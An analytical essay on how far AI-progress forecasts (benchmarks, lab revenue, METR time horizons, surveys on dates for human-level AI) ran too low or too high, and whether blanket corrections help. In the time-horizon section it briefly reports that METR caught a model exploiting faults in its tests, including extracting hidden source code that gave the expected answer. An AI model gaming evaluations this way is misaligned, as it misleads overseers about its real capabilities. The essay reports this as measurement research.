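The tournament shows that a group can know about its bias and still keep much of it, but not how much the warning helped. We can't tell from one participant's comment how many others took the same view, or how much it changed their forecasts. The superforecasters would also have had to raise their MATH forecasts after Minerva anyway.

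Some uplift would have improved these forecasts, though perhaps not the full one. The experts' final median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, and adding 1.94 in log-odds raises it to 96.5%. Their 95th percentile was 95%. They gave the actual score a probability of 21.4%, so it was probably between 80% and 95%. In that case, the full uplift would have overshot, and it would have been closer than the original median only if the score was above about 88%.

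Both groups also expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost about $100m to $180m. Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that this was far too low and that the largest run would probably cost more than $1bn by 2025. Participants who took the MATH result as a warning about their forecasts of benchmark scores may not have applied it to their forecasts of training spending, which was helping to raise those scores.

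### Accurate for one year, too low for three

Metaculus users had forecast 2023 well, but their longer forecasts had a similar problem. In July 2022 they expected the best MATH score to reach 83% in 2024 and 88% in 2025. By 2025 leading models scored over 97% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the test. Adding the 2022 miss to the forecast of 88% gives 98%, which is almost exactly right.

The same uplift, applied to the same website's forecasts from the same day, gave a very poor result for 2023 and a very good one for 2025. The 2025 success was partly luck. The uplift was based on the miss in a forecast made less than a year ahead, and it may not be the right size for a forecast made three years ahead. MATH-500 is also only part of the MATH test, and odds change rapidly near 100%, so a few faulty questions can matter.

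Still, the comparison is a reason not to use a single absorbed share for everything a group publishes. Minerva gave forecasters a good starting point for the following year but less help in predicting how long rapid progress would continue, and they expected it to slow sooner than it did. An analyst in 2023 who concluded from the accurate one-year forecasts that the old bias had disappeared would have been wrong to leave the 2025 forecast unadjusted.

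### Whether AI forecasts had been too low in general

MATH and MMLU became famous partly because the forecasts were so wrong. Steinhardt gave a workshop talk about MATH, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). Analyses of larger sets of questions give much weaker support for a general upward correction than these two benchmarks do.

The forecaster Charles Dillon looked at 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus in July 2021, a month before the Hypermind contest. He found weak and inconclusive evidence that Metaculus users had expected *more* progress than occurred. A correction based on this finding would have lowered the 12.7% forecast for MATH.

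Metaculus published an analysis of 152 AI questions in 2023. For the 64 yes-or-no questions it used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. The community forecast scored 0.207, while always answering 50% scores 0.25. On the 88 questions with numerical answers, the community scored 0.096 on a comparable measure, against 0.172 for treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The forecasts therefore contained useful information, but squaring the errors removes their sign, so the scores can't show whether forecasters expected too much progress or too little.

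The site also publishes a second forecast, corrected for known human biases. To produce it, the site gives more weight to users with good records and then makes the combined forecast more confident. This improved the score on yes-or-no questions from 0.207 to 0.182 but slightly worsened it on numerical questions, from 0.096 to 0.103. The community was already overconfident on some of the questions it got most wrong, and the correction increased that overconfidence.

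The direction of the errors is clearer in an analysis by Open Philanthropy (2023), a charitable funder that had commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers, and Open Philanthropy recorded where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. If forecasters are unbiased, outcomes should fall evenly across the percentiles, and for all 69 questions together they did.

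That result combined errors in opposite directions. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures such as the share prices of technology companies. Some of these quantities are poor measures of AI progress. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about forecasts made since.

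An analyst who pooled these questions would have measured a bias of roughly zero and left the benchmark forecasts too low. Raising every AI forecast by the bias measured on benchmarks alone would have made the forecasts of computing power and paper counts worse, even if the forecasters had made no adjustment themselves.

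## One-year AI forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, AI forecasters had known for more than two years that earlier forecasts for MATH and MMLU had been too low, so they had good reason to raise their forecasts. A survey from that winter covers several measures of AI progress, so the same uplift can be tested on all of them.

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the questions and the background information that respondents saw. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared the predictions with the results.

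The respondents were self-selected, and most found the survey on X or in AI Digest's newsletter. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. This group seems less likely than most to underestimate AI.

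| Measure | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20.0 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
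| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | +$14.4bn |

The median forecaster was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code that the model starts with and 1 matches an expert's solution, so scores aren't percentages and can exceed 1.

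### Before and after o3

In late December, partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24% on FrontierMath, up from the previous record of 2%. The AI Futures Project helped run the survey, and its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 forecasters answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

The early group's median for FrontierMath was about 30 points below the eventual result, and the late group's was about 10 points above it. The combined median of 40% was very close to the result partly because it mixed the two groups. If AI Digest had closed the survey in mid-December, the FrontierMath forecasts would have been far too low, as the forecasts for MATH were. Adding 30 points would have corrected the early group's median but left the late group's about 40 points too high.

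The late group was responding to a new fact rather than correcting for past misses, and seems to have overreacted. Epoch AI's analyst admits to making the same mistake in May 2025, when predicting that the FrontierMath score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year.

### The same uplift for every benchmark

The respondents' absorbed share is unknown because no one recorded what they would have predicted without knowing about the 2022 misses. The results can still show whether a further uplift would have helped. Suppose an analyst in January 2025 believed that forecasters always underestimate AI and added the same number of points to all four percentage forecasts. An uplift of ten points would be about the size of the 2022 miss on MMLU. The table gives absolute errors.

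| Benchmark | No uplift | 10 points added | 20 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.1 | 17.1 | 27.1 |
| Cybench | 20.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| OSWorld | 12.6 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| FrontierMath | 0.7 | 9.3 | 19.3 |
| Total | 40.4 | 39.0 | 53.8 |

Adding 10 points reduces the total error by only 1.4 points, to 39.0, and no other uniform uplift would have done better. Between 0.7 and 12.6 points, each extra point moves the Cybench and OSWorld forecasts one point closer to their results and the other two one point further away, so the total doesn't change. Adding 20 points makes the forecasts clearly worse. It raises the SWE-bench Verified forecast to an impossible 108%, and even with that forecast capped at 100%, the total error is 45.8.

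Adding 10 points slightly reduces the total error if the OSWorld score is 72.6%, but Epoch AI first recorded that score as 66.3%. With the original figure, adding 10 points raises the total error from 34.1 to 40.1. OSWorld scores are also hard to forecast because the test's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages.

The case for a small uplift is slightly better in log-odds, the scale used for MATH and MMLU. Adding the 2022 MMLU miss (0.44) to all four forecasts reduces the total error from 40.4 points to about 34, but raises it by about one point if the earlier OSWorld figure is used. Adding the 2022 MATH miss (1.94) raises the total to about 87 points and puts the FrontierMath forecast at 82%, twice the actual score.

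The causes of the individual errors are another reason not to apply a general correction. AI Digest had told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that an American government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. The median forecast was a rise of 27 points, which from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. Epoch AI also suspects that some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Neither factor would make someone underestimate progress in mathematics or software.

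Three members of the AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting very rapid progress, ranked 10th, 16th and 41st for accuracy out of 413 forecasters. Their worst forecasts, one on SWE-bench Verified and two on RE-Bench, all overestimated progress. Across the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

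### Why revenue needed its own correction

The survey's largest miss was on annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The result was 90% above the median forecast, so raising the forecast by 10% or 20% would have given $17.6bn or $19.2bn, both far too low. Raising it by 90% would have matched the result, but the same increase applied to the Cybench forecast would have given an impossible score of 118%.

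Some respondents gave a range as well as a single number, and these ranges also missed more often for revenue. AI Digest had asked for ranges that would contain the answer 80% of the time. They contained it 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and 58% of the time for revenue.

The forecasts missed partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The $4.7bn figure relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but Epoch AI now puts the companies' annualised revenue at the end of that year at about $6.4bn. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling $6.4bn gives $19.2bn, so the better figure would have reduced the error but not eliminated it.

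The median forecast of $16bn was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4bn would have given $21.8bn. Starting from the old figure therefore made the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.36, and unexpectedly fast growth accounts for a further factor of 1.40, which multiply to the full miss of 1.9.

Only the second factor, underestimating growth, is a reason to correct the next forecast, and an uplift of 40% would cover it. Once forecasters have an up-to-date starting figure, an analyst who still adds 90% is also correcting for a mistake in the questionnaire that no longer affects them.

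Respondents' forecast was too high on another question about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Raising every forecast of AI's real-world effects by the size of the revenue underestimate would have made this one less accurate.

### Measuring a time horizon

Forecasters making predictions for 2026 could use a newer measure from METR, a nonprofit research group. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that an AI model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

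METR measures or estimates how long people take to complete each of a large set of tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model usually succeeds at most of the short tasks and fewer of the long ones. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Its *80% time horizon*, where the curve crosses 80%, is much shorter. Task length is the time a person takes, so a model with a 50% horizon of five hours may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

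In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) traces the 50% horizon from about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. In February 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find where a model begins to fail, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for the model. Its collection had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

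Cheating makes the estimates less certain. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting faults in the test more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon METR calculated depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

Critics also doubt that the horizons apply to ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its sample of human testers is small and biased. For example, METR uses only tasks that a computer can score automatically, which excludes work that calls for more judgment. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside AI companies show much shorter horizons than METR's chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports him. In October 2026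 its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. But *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports the company's caution that staff chose which tasks to give the agents and may have chosen harder ones as the agents improved.

A forecast of METR's time horizon can be right even if the horizon is a poor guide to real work. If METR's figure for 2026 turns out to be double what forecasters expected, it doesn't follow that they underestimated AI's usefulness in an office by the same factor, so applying the same correction to forecasts of usefulness could be a mistake.

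### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, came third in the AI Digest survey. She registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. When she reviewed them a year later, she found that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath and greatly underestimated revenue. She had predicted about $17bn, and she gives the actual figure as about $30.5bn. An analyst using this record would have lowered her next benchmark forecasts and raised her next revenue forecast.

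On 14 January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the end of that year. The longest 50% horizon at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 would have given somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because progress might have sped up recently, she raised this to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

Cotra published both her trend estimate and her forecast, so readers can see that she had already adjusted upward by a little over four hours, roughly a fifth of the trend estimate. She did this because the long-run trend might be too slow, not to correct for her own past errors, which on benchmarks had mostly been overestimates.

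The adjustment soon looked too small. By March, METR had published its estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who by then worked at METR, called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative. She now guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. This change was far larger than her January adjustment, but most of it was a response to new evidence, including some software projects that would take a person weeks or months.

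In November METR released a new version of its measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these measurements as getting harder to make. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Models were weaker on the tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

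Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, Cotra's January forecast was already too low by a factor of about 1.7. Her adjustment had covered roughly a quarter of the gap between the trend estimate and 40 hours, measured in doublings.

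Cotra's March guess of 100 hours may turn out to be closer than her January forecast of 24. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, and at the reported pace a model released at the end of December would have a horizon of about 85 hours. If no company beats Astra by then, the January forecast will be closer. METR's new tasks also differ from the ones Cotra had in mind, so part of the difference may come from the change of test.

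Cotra's 2025 benchmark forecasts had been too high, so an analyst who corrected for that record would have lowered her 24-hour forecast and increased its error.

### The capability index and revenue

Cotra also forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score in arbitrary units. The highest score in January was 154, and the index had been rising by 15.5 points a year. At that pace it would reach 169 by 31 December. Cotra forecast 169, so on this measure she made no visible adjustment to the trend in either direction.

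In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives Astra the highest score, 166. Epoch AI estimates that the index has been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's own version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At either rate, a score of 166 in early September would become about 171 by the end of December, so the forecast of 169 needs little or no correction. Raising it by just 5% would give 177, about six points too high.

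Cotra forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $110bn in December 2026, with a 20% chance of less than $60bn and a 20% chance of more than $300bn. She described this as about a fivefold increase, but $110bn is only 3.6 times the $30.5bn she gave for December 2025. A fivefold increase would be about $152bn. An analyst trying to work out her adjustment would therefore get a different answer from her explanation than from her dollar figure.

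Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, reports annualised revenue of $81bn from a November filing. If Anthropic stays at that level, the total will pass Cotra's forecast if OpenAI and xAI add more than $29bn between them, which looks likely.

The right size for the uplift is harder to determine. The 2025 result was about 1.8 times her forecast, and applying that factor to $110bn gives $197bn. But she too had started from the survey's old revenue figure. If she had applied the same expected growth to $6.4bn, she would have predicted about $24bn for 2025, and the result would have been only 1.26 times that. This smaller factor gives $139bn for 2026. The larger correction will be more accurate than the original $110bn only if the 2026 total exceeds about $154bn. For the smaller correction, the threshold is about $124bn.

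Growth in 2026 has also been uneven, so any correction based on one year is risky. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes a slowdown in the company's accounts. The figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) imply that quarterly revenue rose by about 145% between the first and second quarters, to $11.56bn, and by 47% between the second and third, to $16.96bn. The annualised figure jumped again within a month, although Ehsan notes that the company warned investors of slower growth.

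In August Cotra checked ten more specific predictions about what AI systems would be able to do by the end of the year. She judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, though not in every field. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, while video and practical organising were roughly on schedule. She decided against automatically raising her probabilities for more extreme developments because she had picked milestones that were easy to define, which also tend to be easier for AI. Her caution fits the rest of her record, in which different kinds of forecast needed different corrections.

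### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, as well as superforecasters, for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. On average, panellists expect slower AI progress than the AI Digest respondents do, and some of their short-term forecasts have already proved much too low.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, reaching the 2030 forecast five years early. Models may do worse on later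 sets, but the official result for 2026 can no longer be lower than 33%.

The signed error is therefore at least +19 points. Adding 20 points would have raised this forecast to 34%, but would have made the AI Digest forecasts for 2025 less accurate.

However, the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Institute's article. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five of them, and a forecast of 14% meant solving about two. When the panel made its forecasts, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 added two to that total, which the reader took as evidence of a smaller advance than the scores suggest. The median forecast also seems to have been too cautious from the start, because existing models could together solve 20% of the problems, more than the 14% that experts expected from the best single model a year later.

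The panel had a similar problem with time horizons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that an AI model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two.

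Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run trend that Cotra had thought in January might be too slow. By April, however, forecasters had more evidence of faster growth. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months after the Mythos result, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of the year, more than three times what the median expert expected. METR's change of tasks may complicate the comparison, but the experts' forecast probably needed a large uplift. The median expert didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028.

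Even within the panel, the same uplift wouldn't have suited every forecaster. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard programming problems by 2030, almost twice the median expert's forecast. Adding the median expert's miss to these superforecasters' forecasts would have corrected for a bias they may not have had.

The panel finished its programming forecasts on 20 December 2025, and Cotra published her index forecast less than four weeks later. Both concerned AI capabilities at the end of 2026, but the panel's forecast was at least 19 points too low, while Cotra's still looks almost exactly right. Raising both because AI forecasters had underestimated progress before would have improved the panel's forecast and made Cotra's worse. There were signs at the time that only the panel's needed raising, since its median was below what existing models could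 already solve between them, while Cotra's forecast was in line with the index's recent growth.

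## Revised dates for human-level AI since 2022

Forecasts of when AI will match people at everything can't yet be checked against outcomes, as forecasts for the end of 2026 soon can. An analyst therefore can't measure whether they tend to be too early or too late, or by how much. The only record is the forecasts themselves, and several groups have now published more than one.

Most of these dates are earlier than they were in 2022. That could be because forecasters saw better systems, different people answered, or forecasters decided that dates like theirs are usually too late. Only the last reason is an embedded adjustment.

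### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. It asks when *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and assume that science continues without major disruption. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey, an earlier definition required only that a machine do most professions as well as a typical human.

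AI Impacts asks other respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which sounds like almost the same event.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of doing every task | 50% chance of doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

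The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates for the first three surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. AI Impacts did not publish the fourth survey until September 2026. The dates for that survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey.

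Each of these dates, usually called a median, is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reached 50%, not the middle answer. In 2022 and 2023 each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises against quoting the 50% year alone, and suggests saying that experts see a 20% chance of full automation being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A move of 13 years looks modest next to that 55-year range.

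The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet the forecast dates for the two were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024. Within the HLMI question, respondents who gave a year for each probability put the 50% point 17 years away in 2023, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. AI Impacts used both versions in 2022 and 2023, so wording doesn't explain the change between those surveys. Even the later 2023 answer was sooner than the combined 2022 answer, which was 37 years away.

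### What moved the date by 13 years

The 2022 survey is easy to compare with the 2016 one because AI Impacts reused almost all the questions and again contacted authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. The wider invitation list explains little of the 13-year change, because 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at the original two conferences, and Grace and colleagues found that these respondents' opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

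*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. If the surveys attracted them equally in both years, this affects each date but not the revision between them.

Comparing two samples can also hide how individuals' forecasts changed. In 2019 another team resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that these respondents' combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. Researchers surveyed for the first time gave 2060, using a slightly different definition. Comparing the new respondents with the 2016 sample would have shown almost no change, although the original respondents' date had moved 14 years later. The 13-year revision also compares two separate samples, so it doesn't show how far any particular researcher's forecast moved.

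OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys. This is the obvious explanation for most of the shift, since the new systems gave researchers who had been unsure about language models reason to reconsider. But their forecasts for specific tasks moved less than their forecasts for HLMI. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website. The expected dates came earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average move of one year.

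About 14 months passed between the surveys, so a forecast date that moved one year earlier shortened the expected wait by about 2.2 years. For a task ten years away in 2022, that is a cut of roughly a fifth. The wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24. If researchers had only concluded that AI was progressing faster, both waits should have shrunk by a similar proportion. The larger cut for HLMI could mean that researchers had also adjusted for their known bias, but it could equally mean that ChatGPT persuaded them that one kind of system might eventually do everything.

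Another survey question gives a rough idea of what researchers would forecast before adjusting for bias. AI Impacts asked them how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. At the same rate, the median area would reach it in 19 years. If researchers had started from that extrapolation and then corrected for a habit of predicting dates that are too late, their published forecast for HLMI would have been under 19 years, but it was 24. This is only mild evidence against a large adjustment already being included in the forecast, because HLMI requires every area to reach human level, including the slowest.

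The older task forecasts point the same way. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, 15 had *later* dates by the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That would be odd for a group that had decided its dates were generally too late. (Some slippage is unavoidable, because a task that people expected in 2020 and still haven't seen must get a new date.)

So new systems were probably a major cause and the change in venues a minor one. We can't tell from the surveys how many of the 13 years, if any, came from respondents allowing for past misses.

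The five-year move in the next survey has the same problem and a weaker sample. AI Impacts recruited from the same six venues, but only 10% of those invited answered, down from 15%. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The answers were nearly two years old when they were published, so an analyst who moves the 2042 date earlier because of what AI systems did in 2025 and 2026 is adding new facts rather than correcting a bias.

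### The revision test

Without outcomes, an analyst can still check whether forecasters take in evidence fully as it arrives. If a forecast uses everything known today, nobody should be able to predict which way it will move next. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. If F(t) is the forecast made at time t, then

expected value of F(t+1) − F(t), given everything known at t, = 0.

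Forecasters already know their previous revision when they make a new forecast, so it shouldn't predict the next revision. A long series of revisions in the same direction suggests that forecasters account for only part of the evidence each time.

If new evidence justifies a date 20 years earlier, but forecasters close only half the remaining gap at each survey, their revisions will be 10 years, then 5, then 2.5. More generally, if they close a share k of the gap each time, each revision is 1 − k times the one before.

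The last two revisions moved the HLMI date earlier by 13 years and then by 5. The second revision was 0.38 times the first, so k, the share of the remaining gap that each revision closes, is about 0.62. The original gap would then have been about 21 years. Researchers have closed 18 of those years, so the absorbed share is about 0.85. Closing the remaining three years or so would move the date to 2039.

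I put almost no weight on the 2039 date. Any two revisions in the same direction will produce this kind of answer if the second is smaller than the first. The calculation also assumes that researchers learned nothing new between October 2023 and December 2024, but models improved a great deal in that time. The whole five-year revision could be a sensible response to that improvement.

Chance could also produce the pattern. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, the second would match the first half the time. Counting the move from 2061 to 2060 gives three revisions in the same direction, which would happen a quarter of the time, but one year is too small a move to distinguish from sampling noise. The 13-year move is large enough to distinguish. Grace and colleagues tested it on the respondents who gave a year for each probability and found it highly significant. The occupation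 dates from the same surveys reversed direction, moving 28 years later, then 48 years earlier, then 18 years earlier.

The test needs care even with a longer series. When each survey draws a new sample, sampling noise makes changes in opinion look less persistent than they are. If the 2023 respondents happened to favour early dates, their answers exaggerated the first revision and shrank the second.

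The equation is exact for a probability or an average, but not for a median date. Suppose an invention has a 10% chance of arriving each year. Until it arrives, the median wait stays at about 6.6 years, so the median date moves a year later every year even if the forecaster makes no mistake. A few revisions to earlier dates are therefore slightly stronger evidence of bias than coin tosses suggest, and a few revisions to later dates are weaker evidence.

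### Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters predict when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. The system must pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car, among other requirements. This target is narrower than HLMI, which covers every task, but it requires a working system, not just the ability to build one.

Grace and colleagues record a Metaculus median that moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in January 2025. The date had moved later by late July 2026, when Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters.

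The series does not show incomplete absorption, because the first revision moved the date eight years earlier and the next moved it a year or two later. An analyst who expected the first revision to repeat would have subtracted another eight years from 2031 and reached 2023, which had already passed.

The later move doesn't show that Metaculus users had overcorrected, either. Their median forecast was six or seven years away in January 2025 and a little over six years away in July 2026. As in the example of the invention, the predicted date had moved back by about as much time as had passed. Users can also change their forecasts on any day, so three widely spaced readings may miss large swings.

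### The expert panel's second reading

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast the year when more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as human labour.

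The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of happening by 2050. The superforecasters' equivalent date was 2047. These dates aren't directly comparable with those from the other groups because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The median expert's overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The experts' conditional probability rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, so it reaches 62.5% around 2057.

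That is 15 years later than the AI Impacts date, even though HLMI includes physical work and so sounds harder to achieve. The panel's requirement that the system be on sale and that most panellists agree it exists may explain some of the difference. The rest is presumably due to who answered and how the organisers asked the questions.

A single survey can't show a revision, but the panel has twice answered another long-range question, about how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Nine months after the first survey, experts had raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters had raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

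These averages cover only the 264 people who answered both times, so a change of respondents can't explain the increase. This revision is therefore cleaner than the one from 2022 to 2023, but it is small, and while 15% of respondents raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by as much. The revision test needs at least one more data point, and several more to be very informative.

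### The AI Futures Project and its scenario

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts along with its reasons for changing them. Its main forecast is for the *Automated Coder*, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This could come long before machines can do every task. The group also forecasts when an AI will match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work.

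In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its members then moved their dates later over the year. By the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026 they moved these medians earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, as the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. The next update made the dates slightly earlier still. The revisions have therefore gone in both directions, and the last two came within months of each other and relied on overlapping evidence.

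The April revision was based mostly on new facts. METR had released a new version of its time horizons, and recent models had done well on it. Both forecasters now thought that horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. Neither forecaster listed a correction for having previously forecast dates that were too late.

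Lifland did adjust his forecast in the other direction. When the group published *AI 2027*, its model gave December 2028 for a slightly more capable kind of AI coder, but his own median was 2030 because he suspected the model had unknown flaws. He still adds time for that reason, though less than before. This is a rare case where readers can see a forecast before and after the forecaster's adjustment. An analyst who subtracted years because AI forecasts are usually too late would have been undoing Lifland's adjustment.

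In early 2026 the group compared the scenario's numerical predictions with the results and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. When it graded the predictions again later, it estimated 70% to 90%. Part of the increase may have come from leaving out predictions about benchmarks for mid-2025 and computing power for late 2025.

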